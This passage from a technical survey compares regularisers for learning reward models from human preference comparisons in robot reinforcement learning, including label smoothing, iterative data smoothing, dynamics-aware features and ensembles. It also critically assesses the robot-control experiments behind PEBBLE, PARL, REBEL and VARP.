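A best-response term can lower the reward for behaviour that nobody has compared, but the algorithm first has to work out what the best response would do. Other regularisers need only the comparisons, the reward model and sometimes the agent's stored experience. They take little compute and are easy to add to a loop like PEBBLE's. But many of them improve the fit only for behaviour that people have compared, so the rewards for other behaviour still depend on how the network extrapolates.

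The plain loss needs help even on compared behaviour, because training never stops widening the gap Δ between the summed rewards of A and B if A beats B every time. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − P), so the gap grows more and more slowly. If it starts at zero and follows the gradient, it satisfies

$$\Delta+\exp(\Delta)=1+t$$

where t is the number of training steps times the step size. The gap is therefore about ln t, which is 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. Stopping early is thus a regulariser in its own right. PEBBLE's limit on the reward for a single step does little here, because two 50-step segments with step rewards between −1 and 1 can still differ by 100.

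### Softening the labels

Label smoothing replaces the label 1 with 1 − ε and the label 0 with ε. With ε = 0.05, the loss is lowest at P = 0.95, so the gap stops at ln 19 ≈ 2.94. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, use it in their algorithm SEER. Rearranging the smoothed loss for one comparison shows what it penalises:

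$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log P-\varepsilon\log(1-P)=-\log P+\varepsilon\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the winner's summed learned reward minus the loser's. Label smoothing therefore adds a regulariser to the plain loss, equal to ε times the average Δ. This regulariser resembles the pessimistic policy-value term, with the winning segments in place of the policy and the losing segments in place of the baseline. If no comparison includes a lunge, the regulariser doesn't include the reward for lunging, and smoothing can change that reward only through weights that the network shares between behaviours.

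Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time looks similar but has the opposite effect on the gap:

| How often A beats B | Gap with the plain loss | Gap with labels smoothed by 0.05 | Gap if 10% of answers are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.25 | No limit |
| 100% | No limit | 2.94 | No limit |

Assuming that some answers are random widens the estimated reward gap, because the underlying preference must then be stronger than the answers suggest. Label smoothing narrows the gap because it treats the answers as too decisive. The random-answer assumption also limits how much one wrong label can add to the loss, whereas label smoothing sets no such limit. The random-answer assumption therefore suits a designer who worries about careless answers, while label smoothing suits one who has few labels and worries about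 overconfidence.

Smoothing gives every clear preference the same target, however strong the preference is. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each. The smoothed labels set a target reward gap of 2.94 for all three pairs, but the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. The loss is lowest when the gap is 2.31 between A and B, 2.31 between B and C, and 4.62 between A and C.

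In a later paper, Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR* (2025), present the same change to the labels as "preference margin regularization" and derive the general limit on the gap, ln((1 − ε)/ε). Like SEER, STAR also restrains the policy. It learns a second, cautious value function Q_c, whose updates use only actions from the replay buffer, and forms a reference policy π_c that chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q_c). As a loss, the policy's objective is

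$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,\pi_\theta(s))\right]+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_c)$$

where η is the weight of the penalty. Both papers print the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would drive the policy away from the reference. STAR's pseudocode also refers to the plain reward loss instead of the smoothed one, so a programmer has to correct both.

The STAR experiments tested the two regularisers separately, with a perfect scripted teacher. The first row gives the true return, and the other two give success rates.

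| Task | Neither | Soft labels only | Policy penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (cheetah) | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 |
| Opening a window | 10.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 41.6% | 51.4% | 59.7% | 81.2% |

Soft labels help on every task, but the policy penalty alone helps more. The penalty also addresses a different error, the value function's overestimation of the policy's true value. On the cheetah task, STAR overestimated this value by 7%, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier methods.

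Bai and colleagues report an average advantage of 34.8% over the best earlier method when the agent can collect new behaviour. They report 29.7% for recorded data, but their table doesn't support a figure that large. On the two groups of tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour, STAR's totals are only 5% and 3% above those of the strongest competitor that learns from preferences. On a third group, of robot-arm tasks, STAR scores 77.0 and a competitor scores 79.3. SEER's scores on all these recorded datasets are identical to STAR's, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence.

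In the STAR tests, even ε = 0.01, which limits the gap to about 4.6, helped noticeably, while very large values introduced bias. The best value was smaller on tasks with more labels. The SEER paper had attributed the same pattern to difficulty, with smaller values working better on harder tasks. The harder tasks also had more labels, so these tests can't separate the two explanations, but the number of labels is more plausible in theory. A fixed ε can turn an observed preference of 80% into 77% however many people answer, so ε should shrink as labels accumulate, like the weight of a policy-value term.

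### Letting the labels drift

Some pairs need more smoothing than others. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) addresses the earlier case of an option that wins its only comparison, against a better option. If nothing bounds the rewards, the plain fit gives that option an infinite lead, and subtracting a finite allowance for uncertainty leaves the lead infinite. In simulations, this pessimistic estimate overfitted just as the plain one did.

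Their method trains the reward model on the labels and then moves each label part of the way to the model's prediction:

$$y\leftarrow(1-\rho)\,y+\rho\,P_\nu$$

A larger ρ makes the labels move faster. A common pair produces large updates to the reward, so its gap reaches the fitted value before its label moves much. A rare pair barely changes the reward, so its label moves to about one half before a gap develops.

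Zhu and colleagues prove that their equations for a single pair come to rest only at a gap of zero, which would mean that the method works only if training stops in time. But those equations don't match the algorithm. In the equations, labels from comparisons that A won drift towards P and labels from comparisons that B won drift towards 1 − P, whereas in the algorithm both drift towards P. With small steps and one isolated pair, the algorithm keeps the average label plus kΔ constant, where k is the speed of the labels divided by the speed of the gap. It therefore comes to rest where

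$$P+k\Delta=w$$

and w is the share of comparisons that A won. The same gap minimises the plain loss plus (k/2)Δ². The method thus amounts to a penalty on the squared gap, with a weight k that is inversely proportional to the number of times people compared the pair. Take k = 10/n for a pair with n comparisons. If A won 73% of 1,000 comparisons, the gap is 0.95 instead of 0.99. If A won the only comparison, the gap is 0.05 instead of unlimited.

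This derivation describes the language-model experiments only loosely, because they used ρ = 0.7. After three passes through the data, the original answer makes up only 2.7% of each label, so the model has to learn almost everything in the first pass or two. The experiments used reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters and a 6-billion-parameter model as the true reward. Standard training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the test loss of iterative data smoothing kept falling. A policy trained on the standard reward model started to lose true reward within a few thousand steps, but with iterative data smoothing the true reward continued to rise.

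Early stopping already provides some of this protection. If all rewards start equal, a single gradient step gives each option a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses, so an option that won its only comparison scores just 1. But the step also favours the options people compared most often. An option that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons scores 200, while one that won 90 of 100 scores only 80.

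### Penalising weights and centring outputs

A weight penalty, such as the one Christiano and colleagues used, adds λ times the sum of the squared network weights to the loss. Unlike label smoothing, it can directly affect rewards for behaviour that nobody compared.

Suppose the learned reward is w₁ × speed + w₂ × uprightness, and the only comparisons are between striding, with features (1, 1), and lying still, with features (0, 0). The answers constrain only w₁ + w₂. If a sum of 2 fits them best, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1) fit equally well, and the penalty selects (1, 1) because it has the smallest sum of squares. A lunge with features (1, 0) then gets a reward of 1, half as much as striding, whereas without the penalty it could have got 2 or 3.

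But a lunge at triple speed earns 3, more than striding does. The penalty keeps the weights small, but the policy can still reach inputs far larger than any in the data. Tien and colleagues' reaching arm failed this way when a small positive weight on joint speed produced a large reward for spinning.

Centring the outputs deals with the constant that comparisons of equal-length segments leave undetermined. A simple version penalises the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair:

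$$\Omega(\nu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(R_\nu(\sigma^1)+R_\nu(\sigma^2)\right)^2\right]$$

The preference loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so for a single pair the penalty shifts both rewards without changing the gap. A pair with a gap of 2.94 ends up at 1.47 and −1.47. With many overlapping pairs, a penalty on each pair can distort the fit, because it pushes every pair towards the same midpoint. Penalising the square of the average reward over the whole dataset avoids this.

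In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) require the trajectory rewards to sum to zero. A trajectory's reward then equals the log-odds that it is preferred to one with average reward.

Centring keeps the outputs from drifting, which is useful when the loss also contains a policy value. It doesn't limit the gap between winners and losers, or the reward for a lunge that appears in no comparison. It can do harm in tasks that end early, because adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour earns the highest return. A below-average walker earns a negative reward at every step, so if a fall ends the episode, it can increase its return by falling over.

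### Protecting the features

A reward network turns its input into internal features and computes the reward from them. If it is trained on few comparisons, it may keep only the features that happen to separate the winners from the losers. Training it on a second task as well can preserve other features.

For language, the second task can be the one the model already knows. Zhu and colleagues, for example, made their reward models by taking a language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a score. A designer can instead keep the old last layer next to the new one and go on training it to generate text:

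$$L(\nu)=L_{\text{fit}}(\nu)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\nu(a\mid x)\right]$$

Here p_ν(a | x) is the model's probability of response a given prompt x. Both layers use the same hidden states, so the text loss penalises changes to those states that would make the model worse at generating text. But it doesn't determine how much reward to assign to any feature the hidden states still represent. For instance, if all the compared answers were polite, the hidden states may still distinguish polite from rude answers, but the comparisons don't show which should score higher.

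For robots, the second task can be to predict what happens next. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues use this task in their method, REED (*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, 2023).

1. One network encodes the state and another encodes the action. A third combines the two codes into a single set of features.
2. A small additional network uses these features to predict the code of the next state. It trains on every step in the replay buffer, whether or not anyone has compared it.
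3. A linear layer computes the reward from the same features and trains on the comparisons in the usual way.

Step 2 has two versions. The distillation version maximises the similarity between the predicted and actual code. The contrastive version also requires the prediction to be closer to the true next state than to other states. Suppose people have compared clips in which the walker trips, but none in which it lunges. If both movements lead to the same fall, the prediction task encourages similar features for them, so the low reward for tripping carries over to lunging.

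Metcalf and colleagues tested REED with a perfect scripted teacher and ten random seeds. In the table, a score of 1 means the agent earned as much true reward over training as an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED distillation, 50 labels | REED contrastive, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (walker) | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Walking (four-legged robot) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
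| Running (cheetah) | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The gains are large, but the claim that 50 labels with REED match 500 without it holds only for the four-legged robot. On the other two tasks, 50 labels with REED come fairly close.

The advantage seems to depend on the choice of second task. In tests with camera images as input, Metcalf and colleagues tried a task based on altered images instead. This task raised the walker's score a lot with 1,000 labels but hardly at all with 50, whereas REED helped with both.

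On robot-arm tasks, the distillation version often collapsed. Successive states look very similar, so the network could predict well by giving every state the same code and ignoring the action. The contrastive version avoids this because its network must pick out the true next state, which is impossible if all states share a code. But its gains on these tasks were smaller. With 10,000 labels, it scored 0.47 on the sweeping task, against 0.28 for PEBBLE, but with as many labels on the button-pressing task it only matched PEBBLE.

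REED uses behaviour that the agent has already tried, even if nobody compared it, but has no data on behaviour that the policy has yet to discover. Even for behaviour the agent has tried, REED shapes only the features, and the last layer can still assign too much reward to one of them.

### Creating extra labels

SURF, another extension of PEBBLE, gets more training data from the same answers. It crops labelled segments to shorter ones that keep the original label. It also uses the reward model's predictions as labels for some of the unlabelled pairs, a technique called pseudo-labelling.

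Cropping is valid only if the cropped clip still contains whatever decided the comparison. If a walker strides for 45 steps and then falls, removing the last five steps leaves a clip of good walking that is still labelled as the loser.

Pseudo-labelling has roughly the opposite effect to label smoothing. Suppose the training comparisons include no lunges, but the reward model gives a lunge a 0.99 probability of being preferred to a shuffle. A pseudo-label turns this prediction into a firm answer, and training on it widens the gap between their rewards. This adds a correct label to the training data if the prediction is right, but an error if it is wrong. Pseudo-labelling therefore reaches behaviour that people haven't compared, but it trains the model on its own predictions without checking them.

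The evidence on whether SURF helps is mixed. It scored higher than PEBBLE on average in Metcalf and colleagues' experiments (0.55 against 0.46) but lower in the experiments for STAR (0.43 against 0.53), although the two sets of experiments used different tasks and numbers of labels.

### Measuring uncertainty

Training several reward models and comparing their predictions is the usual way to detect unreliable rewards. A pessimistic designer can subtract a multiple of the models' disagreement from their average prediction, which lowers the reward where they differ.

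This fails when the networks make the same mistake. Write the prediction of network k for some behaviour x as

$$r_k(x)=r(x)+b(x)+e_k(x)$$

where r is the true reward, b is the error that all the networks share and e_k is the error particular to network k. Comparing two networks gives r_k − r_j = e_k − e_j, so b cancels. Adding networks averages out the individual errors but leaves b unchanged. Suppose five networks score a lunge at 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, and its true reward is 0. Their standard deviation is about 0.16. Subtracting twice that from the average still leaves a reward of 2.7.

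Networks trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors. In the example with speed and uprightness, every comparison changes the two weights by the same amount, so training never changes w₁ − w₂. Networks that start near (0, 0) all end near (1, 1) and score the triple-speed lunge at about 3. Their small disagreement comes only from their different starting weights, which are unrelated to how much people know about lunging.

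Disagreement between networks is more informative when they extrapolate differently. This may be why averaging five models removed the falsely high rewards in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid. The spinning arms and the spoons behind the head are harder cases because the data themselves point to the wrong feature.

Xu and colleagues make a related criticism, that nobody has explained how an ensemble's disagreement relates to uncertainty in people's preferences. Their method, UA-PbRL, works with a fixed dataset and estimates uncertainty from how often people have compared a trajectory.

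The first is a prior for each trajectory τ, in the form of a Beta distribution with parameters α_τ and β_τ. Together with the comparisons, it gives the loss

$$L(r)=\sum_i\ell_r(i)-\sum_\tau\left[\alpha_\tau\log\phi_\tau+\beta_\tau\log(1-\phi_\tau)\right],\qquad\phi_\tau=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-r(\tau))}$$

where ℓ_r(i) is the cross-entropy loss for comparison i. The added term has the same effect as α_τ imaginary wins and β_τ imaginary losses against an average trajectory with a reward of 0. With one of each, a trajectory that wins a single real comparison against an average opponent gets a reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 instead of infinity. After 100 wins in a row it gets ln 101 ≈ 4.6.

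UA-PbRL learns α_τ and β_τ from the same comparisons it then fits, so each answer counts twice. If the learned prior follows the vote counts, the single win raises the reward to ln 3 ≈ 1.10. This double counting removes some of the protection against small samples.

The second part is a network that predicts a mean and a spread for the reward at each step. The published loss is the squared difference between a sampled reward and its target. This loss is lowest when the spread is zero, so the spread that Xu and colleagues observe must come from something other than the loss, perhaps from stopping training before it has converged.

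The third part trains a policy to maximise its average return over the worst outcomes instead of over all of them. The experiments included mazes and robots with a risky region, where the researchers added random disturbances to the movement. The table compares UA-PbRL with an ensemble that also used a risk-averse policy. Each cell gives the mean true return, followed by the mean over the worst 10% of episodes.

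| Task | Risk-averse ensemble | UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 25.0; −60.0 | 32.6; −16.6 |
| Maze 2 | 65.8; 48.3 | 65.4; 53.1 |
| Maze 3 | 67.7; 19.2 | 70.3; 48.9 |
| Ant | −1,677; −2,592 | −1,896; −2,215 |
| Swimmer | −2,791; −3,792 | −2,913; −3,498 |

UA-PbRL does better in the worst case on all five tasks but has a lower mean on three. The results for the first and third mazes are uncertain because the worst-case figures vary by more than 50 points between the four seeds. On the two robots, replacing the learned prior with a uniform one made the worst cases about as bad as the ensemble's, so the prior seems to contribute.

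These tests don't separate uncertainty about the reward from danger in the environment. The risky regions had both noisy movement and, by design, fewer comparisons per trajectory. The noisy movement could lead a risk-averse policy to avoid these regions even if the reward were known exactly.

### What happens to the uncompared lunge?

We can compare the methods directly using the earlier example of striding (A), shuffling (B) and the uncompared lunge (C). The assumptions are unchanged, and A still wins 80% of 1,000 comparisons against B.

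| Regulariser | Gap between A and B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.5 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 1.21 | 0.5 |
| Iterative data smoothing, k = 0.01 | 1.31 | 0.5 |
| Centring A and B | 1.39 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.01 times the sum of squared rewards | 1.31 | 0 |
| One imaginary win and one imaginary loss for each behaviour | 1.38 | 0 |

Softer labels and centring don't change C's reward. The squared penalty and the imaginary comparisons bring it to zero, the average reward of what people have seen. This neutral guess is less cautious than a pessimistic best-response term, which can push C's reward to the bottom of the range. Zero is low enough here that the agent still chooses A, but it ranks C above B, even though people have judged B and not C.

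Pseudo-labels, ensembles and dynamics-aware features can also change C's reward, by an amount that depends on how the network extrapolates. If the model is already confident that C is good, pseudo-labels raise C's reward further. An ensemble lowers the reward only if its members disagree. Dynamics-aware features help if C leads to states that people have judged in other clips.

With real networks, even a squared penalty constrains the reward for C much less. The penalty acts on shared weights, so the reward for C depends on which features C has in common with A and B, and optimising a policy can lead to inputs where those features take extreme values.

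Robot experiments don't yet show which of these methods works best. Metcalf and colleagues ran the competing algorithms with the settings from their original papers, which may suit some tasks better than others. The STAR experiments used the same networks, learning rates and batch sizes for all methods, but method-specific settings still differed, and the best ε for STAR varied from task to task. A fair ranking would use the same number of tuning runs for each regulariser and the same policy-learning algorithm, and would score the learned rewards on behaviour absent from the preference comparisons.

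## What has been shown on robot control tasks?

PARL, REBEL and VARP all report that taking the policy into account improves on PEBBLE. Nearly all their evidence comes from simulated robots, and programs labelled most of the clips. The strength of the evidence depends on the tasks, the teacher, and how well PEBBLE performs when its own developers run it.

### Tasks, teachers and oracles

The locomotion tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite. Besides the walker, researchers often use a two-legged cheetah, whose reward rises with its speed up to a set limit, and a four-legged robot that has to walk. The manipulation tasks come from Meta-World, where a simulated arm opens a drawer, presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. Meta-World defines success for each task, so researchers usually report the share of successful episodes.

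The robot arm needs far more comparisons than the walking robots. Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE between 400 and 1,400 comparisons on the locomotion tasks. It got 2,500 to 10,000 for the easier arm tasks, such as opening a window, and for opening a drawer or sweeping the budgets were 25,000 and 50,000. In their tests with people, 200 comparisons took up to an hour, so 50,000 could take 250 hours.

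Both benchmarks also supply a dense reward, which changes a little with every improvement. Lee and colleagues chose dense rewards and numerical measurements for B-Pref because sparse rewards and camera images add other difficulties. A dense reward makes a scripted teacher unusually informative. If the reward were 1 for an open drawer and 0 otherwise, almost every early pair of clips would be a tie. With a dense reward, the teacher can rank one failed attempt above another for coming a centimetre closer, a difference a person might not notice.

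B-Pref's flawed teachers make different kinds of errors. The Bradley-Terry teacher errs mainly on close calls. If two 50-step clips average rewards of 0.50 and 0.52 per step, their sums are 25 and 26, and the teacher picks the worse clip 27% of the time. If the averages are 0.50 and 0.70, it does so about once in 22,000 pairs. The teacher with a 10% error rate is as likely to prefer a fall to a stride as to misjudge two similar strides. The short-sighted teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight.

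Two other teachers use a threshold equal to a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a clip, so it rises as the agent improves. For a walker with a return of 600, an average 50-step clip earns 30, so the threshold is 3. One teacher skips a pair if both clips earn less than the threshold, and the other declares a tie if the clips' rewards differ by less than the threshold. On the four-legged robot, PEBBLE did better with either teacher than with a perfect one, possibly because a firm answer about two nearly equal clips pushes the reward model to separate them too far.

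Lee and colleagues also tested label smoothing as a defence against wrong labels. On the walker, with 500 comparisons and a 10% error rate, it helped only marginally over five runs. Bai and colleagues found larger gains for STAR, but with a perfect teacher. These results are compatible, since smoothing doesn't limit how much a wrong label can add to the loss.

The word "oracle" has several meanings in these papers. In B-Pref it is the perfect teacher. In PARL's plots it is an agent trained directly on the true reward, in REBEL's it is a dotted line at the highest possible return, and in VARP's it is an agent that learns from perfectly labelled comparisons. A method can therefore be close to one oracle and far from another. An agent trained on the true reward isn't a strict upper limit, since APPO outperformed one on two arm tasks.

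### What PEBBLE achieves on its own

With 1,400 perfect labels, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward on all three locomotion tasks. With more labels, it also matched such an agent on six Meta-World tasks. Lee and colleagues averaged these results over ten runs. They also re-implemented the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer policy-learning algorithm. On the locomotion tasks, this version received more labels than PEBBLE but did not match an agent that used the same algorithm with the true reward.

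A regulariser can therefore raise the final score only a little on these tasks when labels are plentiful and correct. It could still reduce the labels or experience the agent needs, or help it learn despite wrong labels. If a paper reports a final score far above PEBBLE's, the first thing to check is why PEBBLE scored so low there.

### PARL on the walker and the arm

Chakraborty and colleagues tested PARL's algorithm, A-PARL, on the walker and on two Meta-World tasks, opening a door and pressing a button. They compared it with PEBBLE, PEBBLE plus SURF's extra labels, and an agent trained on the true reward. In true return averaged over five random seeds, A-PARL came close to the true-reward agent much sooner than the other two methods did.

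The paper reports that A-PARL needs about 63% fewer samples than PEBBLE to reach the same return. If PEBBLE needed a million steps, A-PARL would need 370,000. Elsewhere the paper gives the saving as "up to 63%", so the figure is probably the best result among the three tasks, not their average.

They also inspected the behaviour itself, to check that the agent wasn't exploiting errors in the learned reward. After 500,000 steps, A-PARL's arm opened the door while PEBBLE's got stuck. This check is valuable because it doesn't depend on any reward function. But it shows only one example of each method, and PEBBLE does learn to open doors given enough labels and practice, so it may only be slower to learn.

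The choice of competitors is open to question. Chakraborty and colleagues left out the dynamics-aware rewards of Metcalf and colleagues because, they say, PEBBLE outperforms them, but Metcalf and colleagues mostly found the reverse. Chakraborty and colleagues also say that comparing A-PARL with SURF isn't entirely fair, because SURF uses additional unlabelled data. They ran SURF with what they call controlled augmentations. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes the size of A-PARL's lead over SURF depend partly on a setting they chose.

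Comparing complete algorithms also can't show how much of the saving comes from PARL's response term, which the robot version computes only approximately. Running A-PARL with that term switched off would measure its contribution.

### REBEL on the walker and the cheetah

The first version of the REBEL paper covers only the walker. REBEL reached a true return of about 900 out of a maximum of 1,000, PEBBLE reached about 500, and SURF was in between. REBEL also needed up to 70% fewer samples than the other methods to reach a similar return. The paper doesn't state the number of runs.

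The surprising figure is PEBBLE's 500. Chakraborty and colleagues write that PEBBLE's own paper shows such a gap, but with 1,400 comparisons Lee and colleagues found none on the walking task. There are several possible explanations:

- PEBBLE may have had fewer labels. In the tests of Metcalf and colleagues, it did much worse on the walker when labels were scarce.
- The teacher may have given wrong answers.
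- Training may have been shorter.
- The task may have been different. The paper describes standing, walking and running without specifying which one the curves show, and running is harder than walking.

Any of these would be a legitimate test, but each supports a different claim. For example, if labels were scarce, the result would suggest that REBEL needs fewer labels, but it would give little evidence about what happens when labels are plentiful.

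REBEL's performance depended strongly on λ. Reducing λ improved the return down to a point, below which it got worse, since λ = 0 is meant to reproduce PEBBLE. The sign used in the experiment can't be inferred from this pattern, because a large enough weight outweighs the comparisons with either sign. This sensitivity is also a practical problem, because researchers can choose λ by measuring the true return in a simulation, but not on a real task. They can't use the learned return instead, because the added term changes it directly.

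Choosing the best λ after seeing the results also inflates the method's score. If λ had no effect and returns varied between runs with a standard deviation of 150, the best of five values tried with one run each would still score about 175 points above the mean on average. REBEL's lead is 400 points, so tuning alone probably doesn't explain it, but tuning could explain a good part of it if PEBBLE had no comparable tuning.

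A value of λ is also hard to interpret without the teacher's error rate. Chakraborty and colleagues say they simulate randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes, but not how often these occur. They cite PEBBLE for this practice, although PEBBLE's scripted teacher never errs and the flawed teachers come from B-Pref. In the earlier example, where 5% of answers favoured shuffling, an optimistic term with a weight of 0.05 was enough to make the reward gap grow without limit. With 10% of such answers, the threshold would be 0.1.

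The first version also compares two amounts of feedback and finds that more is better. It describes the low amount as feedback after every 20 episodes and the high amount as feedback after 20 episodes, so at least one must be a misprint.

The later version adds the cheetah and averages three runs. REBEL again earns more true reward than PEBBLE and SURF, but the results appear only as learning curves. This version omits the 70% figure and the test of λ. It also calls the environments "high-dimensional visual", so it is unclear whether the agent learned from camera images or from the usual measurements of posture and motion. Learning from images is much harder, so if the agent did, PEBBLE's published scores would not be a fair comparison.

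Three runs also give only a rough estimate. If two methods vary equally between runs and each has three runs, their averages must differ by about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. With five runs each, the figure is about 1.5, and with ten it is about 0.9. A lead as large as the one in the first version might well be significant, but a small gap between two curves would not be.

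### Separating VARP's sketches from its regulariser

VARP adds sketches of the gripper's path to the images and adds the optimistic value term to the reward loss. Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o to label three Meta-World tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, and sweeping a cube into a hole. To test the regulariser alone, they used a scripted teacher instead.

| What changed | Labels from | Result |
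|---|---|---|
| Sketches | GPT-4o | Accuracy on near-identical end states rose from 68% to 84% |
| Sketches and regulariser | GPT-4o | Success on arm tasks rose from below 50% to about 80%, and episode reward by about 27% |
| Regulariser | Scripted teacher | Higher episode reward on arm tasks |
| Regulariser | Scripted teacher | Episode return on the walker and cheetah rose by 20–30% |

The gain in label accuracy is the clearest of these results. It is measured by comparing the labels with the true reward and does not involve the regulariser. The sketches halved the error rate on the hardest pairs, from 32% to 16%, and also reduced errors on easier pairs. However, sketches may change how many undecided pairs VARP discards, in which case the two accuracy figures describe somewhat different sets of pairs.

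The success rate is also a sound measure, because the benchmark defines success and the learned reward can't inflate it. But it rose to about 80% with both changes in place, and the paper doesn't test policies trained with sketches but without the regulariser, so better labels might account for most of the improvement. PEBBLE often does badly when 10% of labels are wrong, so removing many wrong labels should help a good deal. However, the sketches helped most when the two episodes were nearly equal, and a wrong label does less harm in those cases.

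Episode reward is a much weaker measure. Singh and colleagues define it as the sum of the learned reward over an episode, which is the quantity the value term raises. If the learned return over a 500-step episode is 100, adding 0.054 to the reward at every step raises the return by 27% without changing the robot's movements or the fit to equal-length comparisons. Because those comparisons leave this constant undetermined, the returns of two separately trained reward models aren't comparable even without a value term. One of VARP's baselines uses a score between 0 and 1 from the vision-language model, so its reward is in different units.

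The plots of policy performance on the arm tasks use episode reward, both for the combined method and for the regulariser alone, so they can't show that the regulariser improved the policy. For the walker and the cheetah, the text switches to "episode return" without defining it separately. If this is the true return, as in the experiments for PEBBLE and REBEL, the 20–30% gain is evidence for the regulariser. If it is the learned return, the gain may come from the added term alone.

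Singh and colleagues also report a "misalignment metric", which fell from 0.35 to 0.15 when they added the regulariser, but they don't define it. In one caption they describe comparing the reward model's predictions with preferences derived from the true reward, so the metric may be the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. That would be better evidence than any of the learned returns, because adding a constant to every reward can't change it. But in the text they describe the same plots as showing episode reward, so this reading is a guess.

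### What these experiments leave out

Neither REBEL nor VARP compares the optimistic sign with the pessimistic one, which would only require changing a sign in the code and searching for λ again. Without that comparison, an improvement over PEBBLE can't show that the current policy should get a higher learned reward, because the network might benefit from almost any extra term that keeps it from overfitting a few hundred comparisons.

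The papers also don't report a distance such as EPIC between the learned and the true reward, although the true reward is available in every simulation. Lee and colleagues came closest by plotting PEBBLE's learned reward beside the true one during episodes of the trained policy. The two curves were reasonably well aligned on all the tasks they tested. Those episodes include only the behaviour that the policy settled on, so the plots don't show whether the learned reward would be too high for behaviour that the policy never tried.

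Walking and running may be too easy a test for this kind of regulariser. Tien and colleagues found that learned rewards misled the policy on the arm tasks but not, given enough comparisons, on HalfCheetah. The cheetah in the Control Suite has a similarly simple reward for forward speed. A regulariser may speed up learning on such a task even if the failure it was designed to prevent never occurs. Tien and colleagues' feeding task would be a more revealing test.

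The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the same reward function labels the clips and scores the policy. It measures how well a method recovers a known function, but it can't detect faults in the function itself, such as giving the maximum score for walking on one leg.

All these robot results come from overlapping teams centred on the University of Maryland, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups. Saxena and colleagues tested another bilevel method on the walker, but without PEBBLE as a baseline. To replicate REBEL, an outside team would need to know the sign of the term, the value of λ, the teacher's error rate and the range of the network's outputs.

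### When people give the labels

According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most research on robots that learn from human preferences avoids the cost of human labelling by using a known reward function to label comparisons, except in some qualitative demonstrations. The paper also mentions a method by Xue and colleagues that uses regularisation and constraints to stabilise rewards learned from real human preferences.

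*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) follows the usual practice, testing its method on four simulated locomotion robots with scripted users and altering 16% or 28% of their labels. Each user also weights several features of the movement differently. B-Pref's teachers lack this variation, which makes the simulation more realistic in one respect. When two people want different things, no single true reward explains both sets of answers, even with a regulariser.

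In PEBBLE's paper, Lee and colleagues demonstrated the method by acting as the trainers themselves. They taught a simulated cart to swing a pole with 50 comparisons, a one-legged hopper to do a backflip with another 50, and the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. These tricks have no benchmark reward, so viewers have to judge success from the videos. The trainers knew the algorithm well, and other people might need more comparisons.

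*Residual Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to a controlled experiment. Five volunteers compared pairs of animated clips of a simulated arm opening a window. They answered 20 questions every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps, 400 in all. Over five random seeds, the new method learned faster than PEBBLE and reached a higher success rate.

The method regularises the reward by starting from a designer's rough guess. The total reward is

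$$r(s,a)=r_{\text{prior}}(s,a)+r_\nu(s,a)$$

where r_prior is a simple hand-written reward and r_ν is a correction learned from comparisons. An ordinary reward model has to learn from the comparisons that the hand should approach the window. Here the prior can supply such knowledge from the start, so the comparisons only have to correct what the prior gets wrong. It also gives the model something to fall back on for behaviour that nobody compared. If a weight penalty keeps the correction small there, the total reward stays near the designer's guess instead of near zero. That is helpful only as far as the guess is good. A prior that rewards closeness to the handle, for example, could also reward an arm for hovering beside it, and the comparisons would then have to undo this.

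Two details make the result less impressive than it looks. PEBBLE had only 400 comparisons, while Lee and colleagues used at least 2,500 for opening a window, so its poor performance is hardly surprising. The interface also displayed each clip's cumulative reward as a "soft reference", and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that showing people such a number tends to move their answers towards it. If the displayed number was the benchmark's reward, the volunteers' labels partly reproduced what a scripted teacher would have given.

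### Physical robots and general reward models

Some researchers use preferences to train physical robots. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* mentions work on robots that move politely among people, and work that combines preferences with demonstrations and human corrections. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), researchers collected preferences, built a reward model and fine-tuned manipulation policies in the real world.

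A policy-value term would take longer to estimate on such a robot than in simulation, because a real arm has to perform every episode used to estimate the policy's return. The algorithm could avoid running extra episodes by reusing those it has just recorded for labelling, but a handful of episodes gives a noisy estimate.

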